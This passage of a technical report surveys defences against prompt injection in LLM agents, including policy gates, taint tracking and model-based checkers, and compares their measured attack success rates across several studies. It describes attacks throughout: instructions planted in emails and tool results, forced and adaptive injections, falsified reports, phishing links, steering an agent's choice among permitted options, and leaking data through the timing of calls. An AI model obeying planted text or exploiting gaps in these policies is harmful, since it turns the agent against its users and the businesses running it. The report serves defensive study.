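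1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The planning model never sees the email.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter calls another language model. This quarantined model reads the email but has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
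4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the email, so it inherits the email's tag as untrusted.
5. Before the program sends the reminder, the policy checks the tag on the recipient. If the address is one that the user's policies trust, the message goes out. If it isn't, the system can ask the user.

An instruction planted in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program before anyone opened the email. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false address. Willison proposed using two separate models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that this design left the false-address attack open, and they added the tags and the check in step 5 to address it.

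The tags are part of the state that the gate reads, and the interpreter writes them, so a persuasive email can't change them. Even if the quarantined model wrongly identifies the stranger's address as Bob's, the tag will still mark it as untrusted, so the gate doesn't have to determine which address is right.

But the true address would carry the same tag, so if Bob really did write from a new account, CaMeL would have to refuse or ask the user. Willison quotes Debenedetti and colleagues' own warning that users must write and maintain the policies, and that people who see too many approval requests start to approve everything. CaMeL also solves fewer AgentDojo tasks than an undefended agent, 77% against 84%, according to figures that Aljumaily and colleagues cite.

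### FIDES: labels that combine

CaMeL's tags are a form of *taint tracking*, which means marking data from untrusted sources and following the mark as the data is used. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out precise rules for this and describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. Every piece of data carries an *integrity* label, which shows whether an outsider could have written it, and a *confidentiality* label, which lists who may read it.

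When the system combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Trusted text mixed with untrusted text is untrusted. The permitted readers are those who could read both originals:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one file, and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. FIDES applies the same rule to whatever a language model writes. Nobody can reliably trace which parts of the model's input influenced which parts of its output, so FIDES treats all of the output as possibly influenced by all of the input.

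FIDES checks two rules before a tool call:

- For an action with consequences, the choice of tool and all its arguments must be trusted.
- If a call sends data out, everyone who will receive it must be among its permitted readers.

The confidentiality rule limits what an attacker can learn, but it doesn't prevent an injection, because planted text could still cause a harmful call that leaks nothing. The integrity rule stops planted text from causing such a call, provided the text's source is labeled correctly.

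These rules would soon stop an ordinary agent from working. Once the model reads one email from outside, its whole conversation becomes untrusted, and it can't take any consequential action for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore hides a tool's result in a named variable whenever reading it would make the conversation's label stricter. The model can refer to the variable and pass it on without seeing the contents. If asked to summarise three emails and send the summary to the user on Slack, the model fetches the emails into a variable, has a quarantined model summarise them into another variable, and sends that one. The decision to send and the choice of recipient both remain trusted, so a finer rule for this tool can accept an untrusted message body. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) accordingly treats FIDES and CaMeL as two implementations of the same two-model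 pattern. The main practical difference is that CaMeL's planner writes its program at the start, whereas the planner in FIDES chooses the next call after each result.

Some tasks require the planner to know something about the hidden text, such as whether an email is a complaint. FIDES lets the quarantined model answer in a restricted form and records that form in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and a choice from a list of eight carries three, while free text has no such limit. A policy may accept one untrusted bit in a consequential action and reject untrusted text, on the reasoning that an attacker can't fit an instruction into a yes or no.

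Limiting an answer to one bit is a good defence against smuggled instructions, but that bit can be the entire decision. If the question is "does this customer deserve a refund?", the attacker needs only a yes. The designer has to consider what each answer controls as well as how much information it carries.

FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data. Suppose the agent reads a confidential file and then visits one of two public websites, depending on what the file contains. Neither visit transmits the file's text, but someone watching the traffic could infer something about its contents. Preventing this would in practice mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

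### Fixed rules and task rules

The designs differ in how much of the policy exists before the user asks for anything.

| Design | Fixed in advance | Derived for the task |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore with Cedar | The administrator's rules | Nothing in the rules; the user's identity and the arguments come with each call |
| ToolGate | A contract for each tool | The record of verified results |
| Progent | General rules from the company, the developer or the user | Rules on tools and arguments, drafted by a language model |
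| CaMeL | Rules on the tags that each tool accepts | The program of steps, written from the user's request |
| FIDES | Labels for data sources and rules on labels | The labels on the data read so far |

Progent's general rules take priority over the drafted ones, so a call that the company has forbidden stays forbidden whatever the drafting model writes, even if somebody approves a bad expansion. This protection covers only the calls that the company has forbidden.

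CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all treat the user's request as trusted. This suits a personal assistant, whose user has no reason to attack their own mailbox, but not the shop's chat window, where the person typing may be the attacker. If a customer typed "refund me $800", the system would plan an $800 refund. The shop would have to treat the customer's message as untrusted data and take the task from its own staff or from a fixed procedure for complaints. Its rules on prices and cards would still apply, because they don't depend on who asked.

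### Gates in use in 2026

Companies can now buy a gate or download one. AWS made its AgentCore gate generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The gate runs outside the agent's code, so a security team can edit the rules without changing the agent. Administrators can also write rules in plain English, which the service translates into Cedar.

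AWS chose the Cedar policy language largely because software can analyse it. Cedar has no loops, and a tool can convert its rules into formulas and prove things about them. The tool can find a rule that allows every request, or one that can never allow any, such as a refund rule that requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, an administrator adds a condition to the exception in a discount rule. This looks like a restriction, but the exception now applies less often, so the policy allows orders it used to block, and the analysis reports the new version as more permissive. The analysis can show what a rule allows, but the shop still has to decide whether to refund up to $200 or up to $500.

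Microsoft (2026) released its toolkit for governing agents as open source in April. It accepts rules written in Cedar, YAML (a plain format for settings) and Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a general policy engine that companies already used to control cloud systems before they had AI agents. Microsoft has also published an open specification of when a policy engine should be consulted during an agent's work and what information it should receive each time, since a language like Rego doesn't define either.

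Two features of the toolkit weaken the comparison with a reference monitor. The gate runs in the same layer of Python software as the agent, and according to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a guide to the project, its developers recommend putting agents in separate containers to isolate them at the operating-system level. Without that isolation, code that the agent writes and runs might bypass the gate. Microsoft also describes a classifier that supplements the written rules by looking for dangerous goals, however the request is worded. It can block an action, send it to a person or lower the agent's trust level. If the classifier is a trained model, using it as an extra reason to deny actions is less harmful than using it to grant permission, and the written rules still set the outer limit if every action must also pass them.

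Similarly, Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reports that AWS's gate has also supported Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's content-filtering service, since June 2026. Commercial gates increasingly combine written rules with model judgements, so a buyer who wants the guarantee of fixed rules has to ask which part makes a given decision.

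Anthropic's agent products rely mainly on containment. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, which summarizes an account Anthropic published in May 2026, lists sandboxes, virtual machines and limits on outgoing network traffic, together with classifiers and instructions to the model. Anthropic also reported incidents, including a type in which data left through domains its network rules approved. A rule that approves a whole domain checks only the destination, so it can't distinguish an ordinary upload from a theft. Labeling the data could make it possible to tell them apart.

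There is little public evidence that any mainstream agent product tracks the source of each value as CaMeL does, although companies don't always publish such details. The effort may be one reason. A company can put a Cedar or Rego gate in front of its existing agent's tools, but to adopt CaMeL it would have to rebuild the agent around a planner and an interpreter, label its data sources and write a rule for every tool that matters.

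## How often do attacks succeed when a gate is in place?

In a gated system, a planted instruction does harm only if the model proposes the attacker's action and the gate allows it:

attack success rate = (share of attacks in which the model proposes the attacker's action) × (share of those proposals that the gate allows)

A *guardrail* is a defence that relies on a model's judgement, such as a warning in the prompt or a second model that looks for attacks. Guardrails lower the share of attacks that lead the model to propose the harmful action, and a gate lowers the share in which that action is executed. Aljumaily and colleagues measured proposals and executions separately, so their study shows how much of the protection comes from the gate.

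### Thirteen tasks and two small models

The experiment used a simulated workplace with 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five of the tools read emails, web pages, files or a database. The other seven change something: they send email, post data to a website, write or delete files, edit a configuration, run a shell command, or set a value on an industrial controller. Each task needs one to three tool calls, and the attacker's instruction is hidden in text that the model reads through one of these calls. Some attacks add a call that nobody asked for, and others alter a call that the task needs.

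The agent was Qwen2.5-1.5B or Qwen2.5-7B, open models with about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The tests ran each defence with each model on 156 attack episodes and 78 ordinary ones. To check the independent program that judges each episode, two team members labelled 200 episodes by hand, marking whether the model had proposed the attacker's call. Both agreed with the program on at least 96% of each sample.

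| Defence | 1.5B proposed | 1.5B executed | 7B proposed | 7B executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning, with untrusted text marked as data | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Untrusted text marked as data, plus a detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Task-bound gate | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

The task-bound gate, the strictest in the study, grants permissions for a single task. Models behind it proposed the attacker's action about as often as undefended models did. The 1.5B model proposed it in roughly 100 episodes, and the gate let 2 through. The 7B model proposed it in about 131, and the gate let 12 through.

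All 14 successes came from a single task, in which the attacker gets a false statement into a report the model is allowed to write. There were 12 attack episodes per task, so the attack must have succeeded every time against the 7B model and twice against the 1.5B model. The 7B model's 7.7% rate therefore reflects one task in thirteen. If half the tasks had involved reports like this, its rate might have been near 50% with the same gate. A company can't use 7.7% as a forecast for its own agent, because the figure depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the gate.

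The warning had no measurable effect on the smaller model, but it reduced how often the larger one obeyed the attacks by about a third. The detector was the same Qwen model, asked to classify the text. With the 7B model, it stopped every attack, so it did better than the gate on these attacks. But the attacks used fixed wordings, and nobody tried to write one that the detector would miss.

Aljumaily and colleagues then used the success rate on each task to estimate how often an attacker would succeed given ten independent attempts, using the wording that works best against each defence. The warning alone would fail in 91% of cases with the smaller model and 85% with the larger. The detector would fail in 38% and 0%, respectively. The gate would fail in about 8% with either model, since repeating a request doesn't help when the rules forbid it.

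The gate also did not lower completion rates on ordinary tasks. The 7B model completed 99% of these tasks with or without it. The gate raised the 1.5B model's completion rate from 50% to 71% because it blocked unauthorised actions that this model took by mistake in 40% of undefended episodes. The detector lowered the 1.5B model's completion rate to 37%.

These results overstate the gate's effectiveness in one respect. Its list of permitted actions for each task matches the judge's list of authorised actions, so the two were almost bound to agree on the kinds of action that both cover. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero rate is "partly by construction". A company writing its own policy would have no such list to work from. The researchers' hardened argument check, which doesn't use information about the task, let through 9% of attacks with the smaller model and 22% with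 the larger. These rates may be a better guide to how an ordinary policy would perform.

The smaller model's results are also less certain, because 13% of its attack episodes ended in output that the program couldn't interpret. Some of those outputs may have been attempts to follow the attacker's instructions.

### Results from the simulation

In a separate set of runs, Aljumaily and colleagues replaced the language model with a formula and kept the tools, the gates and the judge as working code. Leaving out an adjustment for each task, the simulated model obeys a planted instruction with probability

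1 / (1 + e^−(*m* + *t* − *d*))

Here *m* is the model's susceptibility, *t* is the strength of the attack, and *d* is the strength of the guardrail, which is set at 1.5 for a warning in the prompt. The warning cuts obedience from 50% to 18% when *m* + *t* is 0, but only from 98% to 92% when *m* + *t* is 4.

As *m* increased from −4, a model that seldom obeys, to 4, a model that nearly always does, the success rate of a single disguised attempt rose from 2.2% to 98.2% with the warning and from 0.5% to 7.7%, again one task in thirteen, with the task-bound gate. With the gate, a more obedient model therefore raises the success rate only up to a ceiling set by the policy and the tasks.

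A simulated compromised model gives a better measure of the gate itself, because it always obeys and tries every attack in the collection on every task. It got an unauthorised action past the gate in 23.1% of episodes (three tasks in thirteen), compared with 100% against guardrails alone. None of the actions that got past the gate scored 8 or more on the 10-point harm scale.

Other simulated results are less reliable. An attacker with up to 25 attempts beat every guardrail in 100% of campaigns, but the simulation assumes that guardrails weaken with each attempt, so this result largely follows from that assumption. Results from the real 7B model with a detector contradict it, at least for fixed attacks. The simulation also assumes that a warning works better than it did in a separate measurement on the 1.5B model, which obeyed in 20 of 144 samples without the warning and 18 of 144 with it.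 The gate's result against a compromised model doesn't depend on either assumption.

### AgentDojo

Thirteen tasks by one team is a small basis for a general claim. Most of the other evidence comes from the AgentDojo benchmark. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, wrote 97 tasks for users and 27 goals for attackers. Within each of the benchmark's four environments (office, chat, travel and banking), they paired every task with every goal:

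(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases

In a banking case, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while planted text tells it to send as much money as possible to the attacker. When the agent stops, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts, mailboxes and calendars to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The team chose not to use a language model as the judge because planted text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

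The benchmark gives three figures: the share of tasks solved without an attack, the share of cases solved correctly under attack, and the attack success rate. All three are necessary because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but solves no tasks.

In 2024, the models tested solved less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's instruction even when they try, so a low attack success rate can mean that the agent is incompetent.

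CaMeL solves 77% of these tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues add that no injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, and that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the undefended agent.

Policy checks can reduce task completion by much more than seven percentage points. Zhou and colleagues reran CaMeL without attacks on the 21 user tasks in AgentDojo's chat environment. Using Claude Opus 4.7, CaMeL completed 15 tasks with its policies switched off and 5 with them on. Their own system, ELBA, fell from 18 completed tasks to 10.

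One of AgentDojo's tasks suggests why a gate interferes with legitimate tasks more in some environments than in others. A user asks the agent to invite Dora to the chat and says that her email address is on her website. That address is untrusted data, so a policy that accepts only trusted recipients has to block the invitation or ask the user. An attacker who wants an invitation would supply an address the same way. Tasks like this make up a larger share of some environments than of others, so an average for the whole benchmark understates the interference in the environments where it is greatest.

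### Forcing the model to obey

Zhou and colleagues first ran the benchmark's standard attacks against Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5. Every attack failed on both ELBA and CaMeL, even with the policies off, so a gate that allowed everything would have received a perfect security score.

The researchers therefore modified the software to make the injections succeed. In ELBA, a main agent passes outside data to a sub-agent with a description of what to do with it. Whenever the data contained the attack's marker, the modified software removed the description and passed on only the attacker's text, so the sub-agent had no other instructions to follow. Each model ran all 105 task-attack pairs seven times, for 735 runs per model.

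| Model | Resisted, no policy | Resisted, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

Adding the policy cut the success rate of forced injections against Opus 4.7 from 42% to zero, but the agent also completed a third fewer of the users' tasks. The pattern was the same for the other models, and the drop in completed tasks was always between 33% and 44%.

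The perfect score depends on a judgement about what counts as harm. AgentDojo's code recorded 29 successful attacks in the 2,940 runs with policies on, all of them aimed at making the agent open a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the 29 runs by hand and decided that opening a page without sending it any data was not a security violation. That is reasonable, but another company might disagree, for instance if it doesn't want outsiders to know that an agent has read their message. As in the 13-task study, the gate's score is nearly perfect when the judge and the policy define harm the same way.

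This is the closest any AgentDojo test comes to a compromised model, and the result is what the invariance argument predicts. The test covers one environment and five attacker goals, all written before ELBA existed. A real attacker who controlled the sub-agent would look at the policy and choose a goal it permits.

### An attacker who knows the gate

Tests with fixed attacks have made defences look stronger than they were. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published model-based defences, adapting their attacks to each one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the twelve had been published with attack success rates near zero.

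Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent to see whether gates would fare better. The agent was again Qwen2.5-7B, which also drafted Progent's rules. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, with every attacker goal, and repeated the whole test three times. They used AgentDojo's standard attack and also wrote one that presents the harmful action as a routine, already approved step, hoping the drafting model would permit it.

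| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The defence held against the adaptive attack, which did worse than the standard attack in chat and better in banking by a margin too small to mean much. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise backfired because text mild enough to look routine to the drafting model was also less likely to make the agent obey. The low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong gate.

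The office environment lowers the averages because no attacks succeeded there, even without a defence. In the run the paper describes in detail, the agent read the planted instruction but went on answering the user's question about appointments. Averaging only banking and chat gives about 39% without a defence, 6% with Progent and 4% under the adaptive attack. Each of these rates is 1.5 times the overall average, so the relative improvement is the same.

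With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. These drawbacks may come partly from using a 7-billion-parameter model to draft rules. Shi and colleagues, who designed Progent, used the much stronger GPT-4o for this, and their own adaptive attacks succeeded in roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of cases.

Narisetty and colleagues' work has not been peer reviewed, and their company, LaunchSafe, sells security tools built on this kind of gate. They acknowledge that they tried neither an automated search for attack text nor an attack that uses only tools the policy already permits. The second omission matters more. The drafting model is the only part of Progent that can be persuaded, and an attacker who can reach the goal within the existing rules doesn't need to persuade it to widen them.

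### When a model does the checking

A check can also be a language model. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes one for customer-service agents. Before the agent changes anything, such as a flight booking, the checking model reads the company's written policy, a checklist for the tool and the whole conversation with the customer. It then allows the tool call, or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing.

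PolicyGuard reads the conversation because many company rules concern what people said. Kang and colleagues find that 29 of the 43 requirements in the test's airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool calls. For example, the agent must offer insurance and get the customer's explicit confirmation before it books. When the researchers removed the dialogue from the checking model's input, none of the 104 runs that required a legitimate change succeeded.

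One test has 24 tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The agent was GPT-5.4, and a task counted as a success only if the agent behaved correctly in all four trials. The unprotected agent succeeded on 18 tasks. It succeeded on 20 when it also reviewed its own actions, and on all 24 when a separate GPT-5.4 served as the checking model.

Kang and colleagues then added three kinds of false claim. With PolicyGuard in place, the agent succeeded on:

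- 21 tasks when the customer falsely claimed a supervisor's approval
- 23 when the customer falsely claimed to have passed an identity check
- 22 when a planted note in the tool results described the action as approved in advance

The unprotected agent's scores were 18, 17 and 16, so the checking model helped even under attack. The drop from 24 is not strong evidence that the claims fooled the checking model. A simpler version of PolicyGuard, without the checklist, went from 22 tasks to 21, 23 and 23, which suggests that a difference of a task or two is mostly chance. With the planted note, changes went through in 2 of 96 trials, and neither followed the planted instruction.

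The result doesn't set an upper limit on how often attacks could succeed. The three claims were fixed in advance, and the attacker had no chance to learn from failures. The customer writes half of the conversation that the checking model reads, so an attacker can keep rewording a claim until it works. Kang and colleagues write that PolicyGuard "raises but does not guarantee policy adherence". They didn't test a rule-based gate against the same three attacks, so it's unclear which kind of check resists them better.

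A company can sometimes turn a fact about the conversation into a record that a fixed gate can look up. If an airline needs explicit confirmation, it can show the customer a button with the price and the flight, and have its own software record the click. The gate then checks for that record, which no wording in the chat can create. This works for confirmations and identity checks, but not for a rule such as "offer a voucher if the customer is upset", where somebody or something has to interpret what the customer wrote.

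### How often current models give in

The Qwen models usually proposed what the attacker wanted, but the strongest models of 2026 rarely do in their developers' tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes indirect injection results from Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% with 15 attempts.

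| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

If attempts were independent, a 0.2% chance of success on each would give about a 3.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and Opus 4.8's 0.5% would give 7.2%. The reported figures are lower, so repeated attempts seem to help the attacker less than independence would predict, presumably because some test cases are much easier to exploit than others and account for most of the successes. The reported figures are not comparable with the 63.0% quoted earlier for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, which comes from a different test with a more persistent attacker.

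OpenAI's own figures cover different attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average against Sol, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, two other versions of GPT-5.6. In Anthropic's comparison, the order was reversed, and Sol was the most robust of the three.

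An agent's setting can affect attack success even more than its model does. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports tests of Opus 4.8 as a web-browsing agent. With its reasoning mode on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. For the earlier Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface in its reasoning mode, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

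Opus 5 has since brought the browser figure down to zero across 129 test scenarios, a large improvement on a hard problem, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports. If the scenarios are a fair sample, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and attackers don't choose their attacks at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The Opus 5 result also applies to the model in Anthropic's own software, so a company that runs it in different software can't assume the same protection.

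An ungated Opus 5 gives in to 0.2% of attacks on a single attempt, while 7.7% of attacks got past the strictest gate in the 13-task study. The two figures come from different tests, but the gap suggests that the choice of model still matters when a gate is in place. A gate does not stop an attack that the policy permits, such as the false report, so without other defences that attack fails only if the model resists it.

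A resistant model reduces the number of harmful proposals that reach the gate, and the gate limits what each one can do. Suppose the online shop receives 10,000 hostile messages a year and 0.2% of them succeed, each leading to one wrongful refund, for a total of 20. Without a gate, the size of these refunds depends on what the attackers ask for and what the payment company will process. The shop's policy caps each refund at $200 unless staff approve more, so without such approval the 20 refunds cost at most $4,000. If the shop switches to a cheaper model and attacks succeed ten times as often, there are 200 wrongful refunds and the maximum loss rises to $40,000, but the limit on each refund is still $200.

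## Which harmful proposals pass because the rules permit them?

In an *in-policy attack*, the policy permits the harmful action, and the attacker neither deceives nor bypasses the gate. In the threat model of *Kairos*, an agent that follows planted instructions serves the attacker while staying within the authority its sandbox grants. Guarantees about gates don't cover such attacks. For example, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) assumes that the policy faithfully expresses what the user wants, and excludes from its guarantee any unsafe action the policy permits.

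Some attacks that the policy permits succeed only because nobody wrote an obvious rule against them. Others are harder to prevent, because any rule that blocked them would also block honest work.

### Two proposals that look the same

Let φ(*a*, *s*) stand for everything the gate reads about action *a* in state *s*: the tool, the arguments and whatever it looks up in the records. A deterministic gate decides from φ alone. So for a legitimate proposal (*a*, *s*) and a harmful one (*a*′, *s*′):

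if φ(*a*, *s*) = φ(*a*′, *s*′), then *g*(*a*, *s*) = *g*(*a*′, *s*′)

When the gate's records don't distinguish two cases, it must allow both or deny both. For example, no record shows whether a customer's blender works, so the gate must give the same verdict to a customer with a broken blender and one with a working blender. Explanations don't affect the verdict, which prevents an attacker from changing it through persuasion but hurts the shop here because a true explanation can't change it either.

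Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help. If the shop writes ten more rules about the order number, the amount, the price and the card, each of them depends only on φ, and so does any combination of them. The new rules can deny the dishonest refund only by denying the honest one too. Take a group of proposals with identical φ, some harmful and some legitimate. Call the share of the harmful ones that get through the *miss rate*. Then, within the group,

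miss rate + false-block rate = 1

Allowing everything gives 1 + 0, and denying everything gives 0 + 1. A gate that denied 30% of the group at random would give 0.7 + 0.3, and the attacker could try again after a denial.

The shop therefore has to decide whether to allow or refuse the whole group. Suppose a wrongful refund costs it $180, and refusing an honest customer costs it $60 in lost business. If a share *q* of these claims is false, allowing them all is better when 180*q* < 60(1 − *q*), or *q* < 25%. But the shop can't rely on last year's *q*, because an attacker who learns that such claims always pass can send more false ones.

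Adding checks helps when the two proposals differ in something the gate already reads but the rules ignore. In the 13-task study, such checks cut the number of attack variants the gates admitted from 27 of 33 to 1. Telling identical proposals apart requires information the gate doesn't yet have, and Aljumaily and colleagues write that what remains after the added checks "cannot be reduced by more argument checking".

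*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* uses a related idea to define security formally. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same gate but never obeys untrusted text. A leak counts against the real agent only if the reference agent doesn't have it. For example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker emails "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. This is allowed under the definition, because a genuine meeting request would have got the attacker the same calendar. If the agent also holds a password-reset code and an injected instruction makes it send the code, that is a violation, because no meeting request would have produced it.

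In the calendar case, the AI system still does something Alice's task didn't authorise, but the planted instruction gives the attacker no new access. A defence against planted instructions therefore can't remove the exposure, though Alice can by changing who may access her calendar.

### False content in a permitted report

In the 13-task study, 14 attacks got past the task-bound gate in runs with real models, all in a task where the agent writes a status report about pressure. The attack makes the report give a false reassurance. The honest call and the attacker's call use the same tool on a file that the task allows, and they differ only in the text, which the gate doesn't interpret. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the gate can pass the same set of attacks with both models they tested, but how often attacks get through depends on how often each model complies.

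A gate could search the report for the false phrase, but it would miss paraphrases. The study's own judge has this weakness because it counts a report as falsified only if the exact phrase appears. When two of the researchers labelled episodes by hand, one of them counted a report the judge had missed, which called the pressure nominal in other words. The count of 14 may therefore be too low.

Requiring the report to give the pressure as a number in its own field would help more, because the gate could then compare that number with the sensor's record. The sentences around the number would still be unprotected. In one of the hand-labelled episodes, the report contained the attacker's phrase next to figures that contradicted it, and a hurried reader might see only the phrase.

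The simulated compromised model got past the same gate in 23.1% of episodes, or 3 tasks in 13. The average harm was 0.69 on the 10-point scale, where an episode scores as high as the worst unauthorised action in it. Dividing 0.69 by 0.231 gives 3, which is the score for writing a file. The result therefore fits three tasks that each ended in a false file and ten in which nothing happened:

(3 × 3 + 10 × 0) / 13 = 9/13 ≈ 0.69

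Aljumaily and colleagues also mention a permitted email with a phishing link among the remaining attacks. Sending an email scores 5, so if one of the three tasks had ended with such an email, the average would have been 11/13, or 0.85.

The figure is low because the scale scores the tool and not the content. Changing the setting of an industrial controller scores 9. A report that falsely says the pressure is normal could cause the same damage by leading an engineer to leave a dangerous setting alone. If one of the three false files were a safety report rated 9, the average harm would rise to 15/13, or 1.15, and 7.7% of episodes would include a severe action (a score of 8 or more) instead of none. If all three were, the average would be 27/13, or 2.08, and 23.1% of episodes would include a severe action. The gate's behavior would be the same in either case. A company that uses such a scale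 should rate each document by what people do after reading it.

False content is also a natural goal for an attacker who has studied the task. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a policy engine, developed mainly at Google, for general-purpose assistants. To test it, they wrote attacks that use only tools the user's task needs. In one, the agent writes a file of walking directions that sends a student through dangerous construction zones. In another, it writes a summary of interview feedback that turns a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation. In both cases, the user asked for the file, and the agent writes it where the user wanted.

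### A harmful link in a permitted message

The shop's agent is allowed to email the customer who placed an order. A planted instruction could make the agent add a link to a fake payment page. The email would still pass the policy check because the recipient is correct and there is no forbidden attachment. The customer has good reason to trust the email because it comes from the shop.

The shop can do better here than with the false report, because software can recognise a link more easily than a lie. The shop can require every web address in outgoing mail to belong to its own site. This rule adds a fact to φ that distinguishes the two emails, but it doesn't cover an email that misleads the customer without a link.

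The shop could go further and let the agent send only prepared messages, with fields that ordinary software fills from the order records. The attacker could then choose which message a customer gets but couldn't write one. But the agent could no longer answer unusual questions, which is one of the main reasons to use a language model.

When an agent finishes a task, it usually reports back to its user. This final answer isn't a tool call, so harmful text in it never reaches the policy check. *Kairos* excludes harm done by response text alone from its threat model, and Tiffany and colleagues' engine can't constrain the final answer. Of the attack cases in the AgentDojo benchmark that their engine failed to prevent, 36% came from one attacker goal, which is only to make the agent output a particular sentence.

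### A bad choice among permitted options

A policy usually permits several actions, and the model picks one. An attacker who influences the choice can do harm without proposing anything forbidden. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to "reply to Bob" when the inbox contains emails from two Bobs. Their engine permits a reply to either, so an attacker who calls himself Bob may get the reply meant for the other Bob. They suggest that the system could detect an ambiguous request and ask the user which Bob they meant.

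When the options differ in cost, the policy limits the loss. Let *c*(*a*) be the cost of option *a*, and *P*(*s*) the set of actions that the gate allows. Steering the choice can then cost the shop at most

max *c*(*a*) − min *c*(*a*), for *a* in *P*(*s*)

Suppose the shop has approved five couriers that charge between $6 and $14 for the same parcel and the same service. Text planted on a courier's web page could make the agent treat the $14 courier as the only reliable one. The shop would lose at most $8 a parcel, or $8,000 on 1,000 parcels. Removing the most expensive courier from the list reduces that figure. Requiring the agent to choose the cheapest courier would reduce it to zero, but ordinary software could follow that rule, so the agent's judgement would add nothing. That judgement is useful only if the policy leaves the agent some choice, which an attacker can then influence.

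A gate also can't stop an agent from doing nothing. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that their engine doesn't intervene when planted text persuades the agent to stop working or refuse the task, because this produces no unauthorised tool call. If an attacker persuades the shop's agent to ignore every complaint about one product, the customers get no refunds.

A compromised agent can also leak confidential information it has read by encoding it in the order or timing of its permitted calls. Tiffany and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this either, because their policies regulate which calls the agent may make but not when it makes them or which permitted route it takes.

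### Permitted steps that do harm together

An agent may need to read the customer database to answer questions, and it may also need to email suppliers. Each action is harmless by itself, but if the agent emails a supplier what it found in the database, the customers' data has left the company. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that many of the violations companies care about are properties of a sequence of actions, which nobody can find by inspecting one step.

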